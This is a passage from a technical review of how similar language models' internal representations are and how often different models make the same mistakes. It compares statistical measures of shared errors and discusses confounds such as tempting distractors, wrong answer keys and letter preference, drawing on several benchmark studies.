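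The average for trained models also combines two different figures, 0.875 for the layers before the answer becomes predictable and 0.274 for those after. The first is about the same as the untrained average, so training may have left the early layers about as similar as before and made only the late ones diverge. This comparison is rough because the untrained average is not split in the same way.

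An equal CKA score also doesn't mean that the vectors hold the same information. Training could replace similarity based on shared words with similarity based on meaning without changing the score. Murphy and Brostow ran a more informative control by putting random weights in the layers of ten models while keeping the trained weights that turn vectors into words. Similarity in J-space was 0.57, compared with 0.78 for fully trained models, so training the layers made models more alike in this experiment. The CKA comparison with untrained models is therefore a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of shared learning, but it doesn't show that trained models are alike mainly because of their architecture.

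### Whether convergence points to one reality

In July, Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, disputed the claim that models converge because they approximate a single underlying reality. They objected that even perfect agreement between models would not establish what their representations are about.

One objection to using similarity scores as evidence of shared representation draws on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and occasionally when the person sees a horse in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person who mistakes a horse for a dog has made no error. A theory of representation has to explain why the state means "dog" and the horse is a mistake. Similarity scores cannot explain this, because they measure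 only how similarly two models arrange their inputs.

Teleosemantic theories tie a state's meaning to its function. In classical versions, that function comes from evolution, so a language model's states would have no meaning. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to arise from learning and feedback as well, so a model's states could have meaning if they reliably guide successful behaviour. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what a model does with its representations. Without such work, they argue, the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

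The objection is sound against the strong reading of the hypothesis, but there is also a modest reading, in which models share only a statistical model of their data. Landau and Keren accept that the modest reading leaves the nature of reality open. Their use of the calibration results as a practical example of Fodor's problem is less convincing, because shuffling can remove only chance similarity and Fodor's problem remains even when the similarity is real.

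Murphy and Brostow supply some evidence of the kind Landau and Keren ask for. They took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and mapped it into Qwen3-VL-2B, which also processes images, using a rotation fitted on other words. When they added the result to one half of a picture showing two dogs, Qwen's output placed an elephant in that half only. Over many such tests with four language models, the method worked 92 percent of the time. With image classifiers trained without text, the rotated directions had only 20 to 23 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own. The direction has similar effects in different models, which a similarity score cannot establish, but this does not show that the models have all found the structure of reality.

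### From similar representations to similar mistakes

Two models that represent a question similarly will make the same mistake only if their later layers also use that representation similarly. Some evidence suggests they do so only partly. Murphy and Brostow pushed pairs of models towards the same word, using each model's own direction for that word, and measured how the probabilities of other words changed. These side effects correlated at only about 0.45 between the two models.

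Usama and Chang come closest to examining mistakes. They sorted the problems by whether two models answered correctly and computed CKA for each group.

| Outcome for the two models | CKA |
|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.959 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both right | 0.897 |

Other explanations for this result are at least as plausible as similar representations leading to shared errors. The models were more alike on hard problems in general, which are the ones both models tend to miss. The groups also differ in size, and uncorrected CKA is higher for smaller groups. CKA was higher when two models gave different answers than when they gave the same one, the opposite of what we would expect if similar representations simply led to shared errors. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports the same pattern for image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of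 labelled photographs.

Usama and Chang also trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's vectors whether it would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. The classifier was right 66 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9 percent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions it relied on changed 1.5 percent of the models' answers, or 5.5 percent on a larger set of problems. The models share some information about whether they will be right, but their answers seem to depend little on it.

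*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) finds consistent trends between language models' CKA and how they behave when they interact, but does not relate CKA to errors. Kim and colleagues found that known characteristics of models, such as accuracy and developer, explained 34 to 62 percent of the variation in how often two models gave the same wrong answer, but their analysis did not include a measure of representations.

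A direct test would measure representational similarity across a large set of open models and check whether pairs with more similar representations give the same wrong answers more often than their accuracy, developer and shared ancestry predict. A stronger test would alter the part of the representation that two models share and check whether their shared errors become less common. None of these studies did either, so similar representations remain a possible but untested explanation for similar mistakes.

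## How shared errors are measured

Measuring how similar two models' mistakes are requires a rule for what counts as the same mistake and an estimate of how many would match by chance. Four scores in current use differ on both points. To compare them, suppose models A and B answer the same 100 four-option questions. A gets 20 wrong and B gets 25 wrong, including 12 that both get wrong. On 8 of those 12, they pick the same wrong option.

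| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 67 |
| Only A right | 13 |
| Only B right | 8 |
| Both wrong, same option | 8 |
| Both wrong, different options | 4 |

### Agreement when both models are wrong

The simplest score is the one Kim and colleagues used. It takes only the questions that both models miss and gives the share on which their answers match:

same wrong answer / both wrong = 8/12 = 0.67

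If two models picked at random among the three wrong options, they would match on a third of the 12 questions, or 4, on average. About 2 percent of such pairs would match on 8 or more. When questions have different numbers of options, the chance rate is Σ *p*(*k*)/(*k* − 1), where *p*(*k*) is the share of questions with *k* options. Kim and colleagues report a chance rate of 0.127 for a set of 12,032 questions, most of which have ten options.

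This score doesn't measure how often both models fail on the same question. If A and B had only one missed question in common out of 100 and gave the same wrong answer to it, they would score 1, even though B correctly answered every other question that A missed.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency for comparing image-recognition networks with people. It uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. The observed overlap is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and the chance overlap follows from their accuracies, *p*(A) and *p*(B):

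observed = (67 + 12)/100 = 0.79

chance = *p*(A)*p*(B) + (1 − *p*(A))(1 − *p*(B)) = 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65

error consistency = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) = 0.14/0.35 = 0.40

Independent errors would give a score of 0, and a score of 1 means the two models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. The correction for chance is essential because two unrelated models with 90 percent accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions.

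*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to interpret the number. It imagines that one model copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some questions and answers independently on the rest. If the two models are equally accurate, the number equals the share of questions copied. If their accuracies differ, the share depends on which model copies. In the example, B would have to copy A on 44 percent of the questions, or A would have to copy B on 37 percent.

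Klein and colleagues also show why small differences in error consistency are unreliable. Unequal accuracy limits the maximum score, so A and B could not exceed 0.86 because B makes five more errors than A. The score is also noisy. With 400 questions, its 95 percent confidence interval can still be about 0.2 wide, and for the 100 questions here, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.2 to 0.6. The noise is worse when accuracy is high. Two models that each get 95 of 100 questions right score −0.05 if they share no errors, 0.16 if they share one and 0.37 if they share two.

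### CAPA

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. To change that, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It also replaces each model's final pick with the probabilities the model gives to all the options, *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) for option *o*:

observed = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*)

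chance = *m*₁*m*₂ + (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) × average of 1/(*k* − 1)

CAPA = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *k* is again the number of options. The factor 1/(*k* − 1) comes from assuming that a model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

If the probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can assign 1 to the option a model picks and 0 to the others. The observed agreement in the example is then (67 + 8)/100 = 0.75, since only matching answers count. Agreement expected by chance is 0.60 + 0.05/3 = 0.617, and CAPA is 0.133/0.383, or about 0.35. When a question has only two options, only one answer is wrong, so this version gives the same result as error consistency.

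The version of CAPA that uses probabilities also depends on how confident the models are. Take a model whose most probable answer is right on 80 of 100 four-option questions, and compare it with an exact copy of itself. If it always gives that answer a probability of 0.97 and the other three options 0.01 each, CAPA is 0.84. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, CAPA is only 0.21. The version that uses single answers gives 1 in both cases. Goel and colleagues found that assistants tended to be overconfident on these questions while base models were well calibrated, so two assistants can get a higher CAPA than two base models even if their most probable answers are no more alike.

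### Agreement on wrong answers

Both error consistency and CAPA give credit for questions that both models get right. A backup model matters only when something goes wrong, so Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, left those questions out:

raw agreement = same wrong answer / at least one model wrong = 8/33 = 0.24

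In their own study each model answers every question five times, and they count all 25 pairings of one model's answers with the other's. Their chance level has two factors:

chance = [*w*(A)*w*(B) / (*w*(A) + *w*(B) − *w*(A)*w*(B))] × *h*

The *w*'s are the models' error rates. The part in brackets is the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is, assuming independent errors. In the example, it is 0.05/0.40 = 0.125. The second factor, *h*, is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If wrong answers spread evenly, *h* is 1/3 and chance is 0.042. The corrected score has the same form as before: (0.242 − 0.042)/(1 − 0.042) = 0.21.

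Tieman and Markou estimate *h* from the other models in the study. For each question that both A and B sometimes get wrong, they pool the other models' wrong answers and calculate the probability that two picked at random match. If ten such answers split 8, 1 and 1 over the three wrong options, that probability is (8 × 7)/(10 × 9) = 0.62. *h* is the average over all such questions. If *h* is 0.6, the chance level in the example rises to 0.075 and the corrected score falls to 0.18.

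The next table keeps the number of errors fixed and changes only how many of the 12 joint misses have matching answers.

| Measure | 0 match | 8 match | 12 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Error consistency | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| CAPA, single answers | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Corrected wrong-answer agreement (*h* = 1/3) | −0.04 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Error consistency stays the same throughout. CAPA is positive even when no wrong answers match, because both models are right on 67 questions, more than the 60 expected by chance. A CAPA above zero therefore does not prove that two models ever give the same wrong answer.

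The choice of measure affects the size of the result more than the ranking of model pairs. On eight benchmarks with fixed options, Tieman and Markou found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 between CAPA and their own corrected score.

### Tempting wrong answers

Real distractors are not equally tempting. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, collected the probabilities that 189 models gave to each option of 31,554 questions. They fitted a model in which the probability of choosing option *k* is proportional to

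exp(*a*(*k*)θ + *c*(*k*))

apart from adjustments for quirks of individual language models. θ is a language model's ability, *c*(*k*) is the option's general pull, and *a*(*k*) describes how that pull changes with ability. From incorrect responses alone, Fei and colleagues could rank the models by ability almost as they could from all the data, with a rank correlation of 0.943. That would not be possible if models spread their wrong answers evenly.

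*FinExam-10K* (2026) tests the assumption on 369 hard questions from professional finance exams. The most popular wrong option typically drew 92 percent of the wrong answers to a question, compared with 61 percent if models had picked evenly among the wrong options. The 61 percent is higher than the 33 or 50 percent one might expect because the most popular option is identified after the answers are counted. For example, if two models pick at random among three wrong options, they have a one-third chance of choosing the same one and a two-thirds chance of choosing different ones, so the top option's expected share is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. *FinExam-10K* points out that exam writers base wrong options on plausible mistakes, so the concentration does not show that the models share an internal cause of error.

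This pull can raise CAPA even when two models are not particularly alike. If A and B made their errors independently, but each question had one distractor that attracted all wrong answers, they would jointly miss about 5 questions and give the same wrong answer each time. CAPA would then be 0.09 instead of zero, or 0.25 if both models had an accuracy of 50 percent. Tieman and Markou's score would be zero in both cases, because the other models would choose the same distractors and *h* would be 1.

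Their correction has two weaknesses. Fei and colleagues' results imply that some distractors attract strong models more than weak ones. Two strong models may then match more often than a baseline pooled from all models predicts, even though any other strong model would have given the same answer. Taking the baseline from models of similar accuracy would reduce this problem. The estimate of *h* is also unreliable on questions that few models miss. If only one other model gets a question wrong, and gives the same wrong answer all five times, that question counts as one where wrong answers always coincide.

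The correction also applies only to which wrong answer the models choose, not to whether they miss the same questions. With *h* = 1, the corrected score in the example is still 0.13, because A and B both miss 12 questions, and they would both miss only 5 if their errors were independent. Some of that excess may arise because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions are so easy that neither model misses them, and on the other 50 A errs 40 percent of the time and B errs 50 percent of the time. Even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, they will both miss about 10 questions. Error consistency would then be 0.29, which is most of the 0.40 in the example. A baseline that removed this effect would need the other models' error rates on each question as well as their choice of wrong answers.

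### Mistakes that all models make

A baseline taken from the other models discounts the mistakes they all make. This is appropriate for testing whether two models are related, for example through distillation. If every model selects the same wrong option, a given pair's agreement on it is no evidence of a special link between them.

It is wrong if the aim is to find out whether B protects against A's errors. When five models all choose the same distractor, a majority vote among them returns that distractor, whatever the reason they chose it. The raw counts are more useful here because they show that on 8 of the 100 questions, someone who asked both A and B would get the same wrong answer twice and have no warning.

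The same problem affects comparisons over time. If all models became more alike, their wrong answers would match more often, *h* would rise, and the correction would subtract part of the change researchers want to detect. Researchers studying trends therefore also need the uncorrected figures.

Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their score combines how often two models fail together with how often they then choose the same wrong answer. Reporting the two separately, as 12 and 8 in the example, would show which one makes the two models look alike.

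### Wrong answer keys

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on a question, two models that both answer it correctly are marked as giving the same wrong answer, which is the strongest form of shared error. Suppose models A and B were marked as giving the same wrong answer on 8 questions, but the key was wrong on 4 of them and both models were right. Correcting the key reduces A's errors from 20 to 16, B's errors from 25 to 21, the questions both miss from 12 to 8, and the questions where they give the same wrong answer from 8 to 4.

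| Measure | Faulty key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Error consistency | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| CAPA, single answers | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Corrected wrong-answer agreement (*h* = 1/3) | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Four faulty questions in 100 account for about half of the last score. The distortion grows as models improve, because they make fewer real errors while the faulty questions remain. Two perfect models would each score 96 percent on this test, and all their apparent errors would match, so error consistency and CAPA with single answers would both be 1.

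A baseline from other models only partly corrects for errors in the answer key. If the other models also give the true answer to questions with a wrong key, *h* is close to 1 on those questions, but the pair still appears to fail together. The models' answers alone aren't enough to tell whether a dozen models share a misconception or the key is wrong, so someone has to recheck the questions that many strong models "miss" in the same way.

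### Letter preference

When a model cannot determine the answer to a multiple-choice question, it may default to a particular letter. Two models that both default to A will give many of the same wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the content of the questions.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 open models on 500 questions from the MMLU benchmark. Each model answered every question four times, with the options rotated so that the correct one appeared once at each letter. With the options in their original order, Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B answered A 81 percent of the time. It was accurate when the correct answer was at A and did worse than random guessing when the correct answer was at any other letter.

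Ali then looked for groups of questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what the models' overall ability would explain. Such a group could mean that some models lack the knowledge those questions require. The largest pattern, however, depended on which letter marked the correct answer. After the answer options were rotated, questions behaved like those that previously had the same correct letter (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and hardly at all like themselves before the rotation (−0.06 to 0.16). Most of the apparent shared ignorance came from one weak model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali removed it, the pattern fell within the range that ability and guessing could produce, although a smaller excess remained elsewhere in the data.

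As a stricter test, Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference passes this test at most once in 256 questions. The remaining excess was marginal, near the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. It depended largely on two pairs of near-duplicate models (Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) and perhaps also on Llama-3.2-1B.

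The other models may still share errors. Ali's method tests for patterns across questions, not similarity between two given models, and it uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. It also has limited statistical power. In simulations, it detected a second ability half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time. Ali did not test whether letter preference also affects studies of shared wrong answers, such as Kim and colleagues'.

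Only small models showed strong letter preferences in this experiment. Three of the 24 models gave one letter in more than half of their replies, and none of those three has more than 1.7 billion parameters. No other model gave its most common letter in more than 35 percent of its replies. Ali also notes that accounting for each model's preferred positions barely improved Fei and colleagues' predictions of which questions models get right, from 83.8 to 84.0 percent. Position can still affect larger models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of graduate-level science questions and found that part of a model's agreement with itself across repeated attempts came from the options' positions.

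A researcher can keep letter preference out of a comparison by showing each model the options in a separate random order and comparing the chosen options by content instead of by letter.

### Shared prompts and random seeds

The test procedure can also make errors coincide, for example when answers share a random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random numbers a program uses to pick tokens. Ali had single models answer the same questions up to 100 times and checked whether certain questions tended to be answered correctly on the same attempts. Since a model's knowledge does not change between attempts, any such pattern must come from the test procedure. All three runs with a shared seed or shared worked examples showed a detectable pattern, while none of the 12 runs with a separate seed for every answer did.

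When all questions in one attempt used the same seed, random numbers that favoured answer B on one question also favoured it on the others. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the mix of answer letters varied about 12 times as much between attempts as it would have by chance. This did not show up in the total number of correct answers, because gains on questions where B was correct cancelled losses elsewhere.

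Worked examples at the start of a prompt had a similar effect. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters of the examples. Qwen2.5-7B did not copy them, but its results were more alike on attempts that shared an example.

Each of these runs used only one model, so they don't show how much seeds or prompts inflate the similarity between competitors' models. Seeds are probably a minor concern, since a shared seed would make two models' answers more alike only if both used the same sampling software and assigned the random numbers to tokens in the same way. Prompts are a more realistic concern, because researchers normally give every model the same prompt to keep the comparison fair, and its examples may push several models towards the same answer letter. Repeating the test with different examples would show which shared wrong answers persist.

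## How often models give the same wrong answer

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option much more often than they would by guessing. Kim and colleagues showed this for hundreds of models, using answers that two public leaderboards had collected.

### Two leaderboards and a set of CVs

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had tested 2,041 of them for the first leaderboard. Kim and colleagues kept 349 of the 500 most accurate. They took every model with usable records from a major developer, and at most five from any individual who had fine-tuned someone else's model. The second leaderboard, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 open and closed models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

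| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

The HELM figure looks much higher mainly because two models choosing among three wrong options will often match by chance. On a scale where 0 percent is the agreement expected from random choice and 100 percent is full agreement, the results are close, at 34 percent on Hugging Face and 40 percent on HELM.

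In a third test, which had no answer options, 20 models from five companies rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated the gap between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Some of that correlation comes from the human ratings. If the person scored a CV two points too high, every model's measured error on it would shift down by two points, even if the models had nothing else in common.

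### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues then ran a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a pair changes its agreement when the others stay fixed. The table gives the effects in percentage points. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
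| Sizes further apart by one standard deviation | −2.2 | no data |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +1.4 | +5.5 |
| Both more accurate by one standard deviation | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On HELM, two equally accurate models from OpenAI and Anthropic would agree on their wrong answers almost as often as two from the same company. In the CV test, being from the same company also had a small effect, which was not statistically significant. Buying from a second supplier therefore seems to add little variety in errors by itself.

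The architecture effect is harder to interpret because the Hugging Face leaderboard includes many fine-tuned versions of other developers' models. A fine-tuned version has the same architecture as the original and usually started from the same weights, but it can count as coming from a different developer. The 7.6 points therefore probably combine the effects of a shared architecture and a shared base model. Using mixture-of-experts layers made no statistically significant difference. With accuracy held fixed, size added only about a tenth of a point per standard deviation.

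Kim and colleagues' margins of error are probably too narrow. Their Hugging Face sample has 60,726 pairs, but each of the 349 models appears in 348 of them, so one unusual model affects hundreds of observations. Tieman and Markou found in their own data that traits of individual models explained 61 to 85 percent of the variation in how pairs ranked on shared errors. The effects of architecture and accuracy are large enough that they would likely remain after correcting for this overlap, but the 2.2-point effect of company on HELM might not.

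### Comparing only competitors

To examine the link with accuracy, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 officially released models, again from the Hugging Face leaderboard, into five bands by accuracy. They averaged each model's CAPA with the other models in its band, leaving out those from the same developer so that the result could not come from companies building one model from another.

CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both question sets, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It also rose within the individual subjects of each set. However, Kim and colleagues used the same 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions from Hugging Face, and probably many of the same models. The two studies are therefore partly analyses of the same data, and HELM is the more independent check.

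Goel and colleagues also looked for reasons behind the trend:

- **Question difficulty.** Strong models make most of their errors on hard questions. If models agreed more on hard questions in general, the trend could come from the questions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder ones, so Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty was not a significant part of the explanation.
- **Instruction tuning.** The trend was stronger among models that developers had trained to follow instructions than among base models.
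- **Architecture.** Models built on Mamba, the state-space design, did not appear different enough to suggest that changing the architecture would make errors more varied.

Goel and colleagues describe these checks as preliminary. The check on instruction tuning is particularly weak because overconfidence alone can raise assistants' CAPA. They did find consistent trends with other similarity scores, though CAPA showed them most clearly. The Mamba result suggests that the architecture effect in Kim and colleagues' regression reflects shared base models more than design.

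### Random guesses or the same tempting option

The link with accuracy may have a simpler explanation. A weak model may guess at random, while a strong one rules out the absurd options and chooses the most plausible wrong one. Strong models would then give the same wrong answer more often, even with no special connection to one another.

Suppose each four-option question has one tempting wrong option. A model that gets the question wrong chooses this option with probability *t* and otherwise picks evenly between the other two wrong ones. Two such models, choosing independently, match with probability:

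match = *t*² + (1 − *t*)²/2

When *t* is one third, both models guess and match 33 percent of the time. When *t* is about 0.75, they match 60 percent of the time, the HELM average. If *t* is 0.6 for weak models and 0.85 for strong ones, agreement rises from 44 to 73 percent. So differences in how tempting the options are could produce both the high average and the trend.

As a rough test, the next table uses Kim and colleagues' coefficients to calculate how often pairs of models from different companies (and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures) would give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. "Weak" and "strong" models have accuracy one standard deviation below and above the average.

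| Pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 39% | 52% |
| One weak, one strong | 38% | 58% |
| Both strong | 45% | 74% |
| Random choice | 13% | 33% |

Weak models do not choose at random. Even two weak models agree about three times as often as they would by chance on Hugging Face, and more than one and a half times as often on HELM. This does not rule out random guessing by very weak models, since the Hugging Face sample starts from the 500 most accurate models.

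On Hugging Face, two weak models also agree slightly more often than a weak and a strong one. If a single tempting option attracted strong models more, a weak model would agree more often with a strong one than with another weak one. Models of similar ability seem instead to favour similar wrong options. This fits Fei and colleagues' finding that a model's rank can almost be worked out from its wrong answers alone. Kim and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and therefore attract more accurate models.

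The trend also depends on which questions count. When Kim and colleagues included questions that only one of the two models got wrong, the trend disappeared on Hugging Face, where strong pairs and weak pairs each gave matching wrong answers about 26 percent of the time. This is probably because accurate models have fewer errors that can overlap, which offsets their greater agreement on the questions they both miss. The trend remained on HELM, at 32 percent for strong pairs and 23 percent for weak ones. There is therefore good evidence that more accurate models choose the same wrong option more often when both fail, but weaker evidence that a second strong model is less likely to correct the first.

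Faulty answer keys could also contribute, since they account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors than of a weak one's. Neither study separates this effect from real shared mistakes.

### Agreement beyond tempting options

Tieman and Markou gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the mathematics sets GSM8K and AIME, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. To account directly for tempting wrong options, their baseline for each pair of models discounts those that the other 36 also tend to choose.

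Agreement still exceeded chance. The corrected score averaged about 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On eight of the ten benchmarks, the chance level was between 2 and 10 percent. At a chance level of 5 percent, a score of 0.14 means that two models give the same wrong answer in about 18 percent of cases where at least one of them is wrong.

The excess is real but moderate, and differences in question difficulty may account for some of it. Individual pairs of models also vary widely around the average. In four examples on GPQA, the uncorrected share ranged from 2 to 47 percent.

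Tieman and Markou wanted to predict which pairs would err alike without giving them any test questions. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers with a file-compression program. Such a program saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take less space together than separately. If *C* is the compressed size, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is:

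distance = [*C*(*xy*) − smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)] / larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

For example, if two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. Two texts can also seem close because they use the same characters in similar amounts. To remove this effect, the researchers scrambled each text, measured the distances again and kept only the part of the original distances that the scrambled distances did not predict.

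Model pairs whose writing was closest by this measure had an average corrected error score of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the most distant pairs. When embeddings were used to measure closeness in meaning, the closest and most distant pairs both had scores within 0.002 of 0.141. Two models can therefore write answers with similar meanings without being especially likely to share errors.

The compression measure is still only a weak predictor of shared errors. With accuracy and closeness in meaning held fixed, its rank correlation with shared errors averaged −0.22, which corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation in ranks. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. It also depended on how the researchers adjusted for accuracy. When they adjusted for accuracy alone, the correlation was −0.14 using ranks and −0.03 using the raw figures.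 Without the scrambling step, the correlation was positive. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models improves a group's answers.

Two of the ten benchmarks include questions selected because models got them wrong. Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models could answer, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, filtered part of its question set against GPT-3. Selecting questions this way makes models more likely to get the same questions wrong, but does not by itself make them choose the same wrong answer.

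### GPT and Claude on the same questions

In a smaller study, Ding compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 four-option GPQA questions. Each model answered every question repeatedly, and Ding used its most common answer to each.

To estimate how often two models would give the same wrong answer by chance, Ding repeatedly shuffled one model's wrong answers among the questions and counted how many matched the other's. This method accounts for a model's uneven use of answer letters. GPT-4.1, for example, chose D only about 15 percent of the time.

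| GPT-4.1 compared with | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Share | Expected share | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

The last column gives the probability of getting at least this many matches from letter preferences alone. The result is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All three rows use the same GPT-4.1 answers and largely the same questions, so the results are not independent. When the models shared an error, on average about 85 percent of GPT-4.1's attempts and 78 percent of Claude's gave that wrong answer, so asking either model again would seldom have revealed the mistake.

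The overlap in errors also differs between pairs of models. Sonnet got about 18 of the 48 questions wrong, and GPT-4.1 missed at least 14 of those, although it missed only about half of the questions overall. Opus got about 20 wrong, and GPT-4.1 missed 12 of those, close to the 10 or so expected if their errors were independent.

Ding's test shuffles answers across questions, so it does not account for wrong options that are especially tempting on a particular question. Such options could explain the matches without any link between GPT and Claude. Some matches may not be errors, since Ding notes that a minority of the questions appear ambiguous or wrongly marked. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, and on one of these every model answered D where the key gives B. Each pair has only 12 to 15 joint errors, so a few flawed questions would change the result considerably.

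### Colombian law

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few English-language benchmarks that developers know well. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions with law students and had legal experts review them. They tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

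How surprising the 87 percent average is depends on how it was calculated. If it is the share of matching pairs, random choice would give 33 percent. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, as in the finance exam results, random choice would give 59 percent on questions that four models missed. With this method, a question that only one model missed would count as 100 percent. The figure points to substantial agreement in either case, but it can't be assumed to measure the same thing as the 60 percent from HELM.

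All 15 models answered the same 95 questions correctly. If every question were equally hard and the models erred independently, their individual accuracies would lead us to expect only about three such questions. Much of the apparent similarity arises because some questions are easy.

All 15 models got the same five questions wrong, and Manrique and colleagues examined why. Two had "both" or "none of the above" as the correct answer, and the models tended to choose a concrete option instead. One referred to a document that the prompt didn't include. The researchers judged another ambiguous, and the last depended on a disputed legal doctrine. The tendency to avoid "both" and "none" is a real shared weakness, but at least two of the other three failures reflect problems with the questions more than with the models.

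Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Strong models grouped together, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that similarity is related more to capability than to which company made the model. But the measure nearly guarantees this result, because it includes agreement on correct answers. Gemini got 90.5 percent of the questions right and Opus 86.9 percent, so the two must agree on at least 77 percent of them, whatever errors they make. Kim and colleagues' finding that company had a small effect on HELM is better evidence for the same conclusion, since it comes only from questions both models got wrong.

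### Medical cases chosen to be difficult

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI products on 32 cases from real patients, most with X-rays. The products included ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek. An orthopaedic surgeon marked each answer as a pass or a fail, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the marks. Of the 224 answers, 47 passed.

Pairs of products got the same verdict on 74.4 percent of cases on average, compared with the 66.8 percent expected if their failures were independent. The expected figure is high because the products failed most cases. Two products that each fail 79 percent of cases independently would both fail about 62 percent and both pass about 4 percent. The observed agreement corresponds to an error consistency of 0.23, a modest excess over chance. All seven products failed on 11 cases, compared with about six expected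 by chance from their individual failure rates.

Products can all fail the same case by making different mistakes. All seven failed the case of a 73-year-old woman who had pain after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. Most diagnosed a fracture around the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. On a hip X-ray, by contrast, all seven missed the same hidden second fracture.

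Agreement was closer on the 11 multiple-choice cases. A majority of the products chose the same wrong option on nine of them. If each product had been right a fifth of the time and had otherwise picked one of three wrong options at random, this would have happened in about three cases.

But the researchers' choice of cases and answer options makes agreement more likely. They included a case only if the clinicians expected one of its features, such as an easily overlooked finding, to make an answer based on familiar patterns wrong. Several of the wrong options were answers that some products had given when shown the case without options, and those products are likely to choose them again. The cases are also fewer than they seem, because six patients appear twice, once with answer options and once without.

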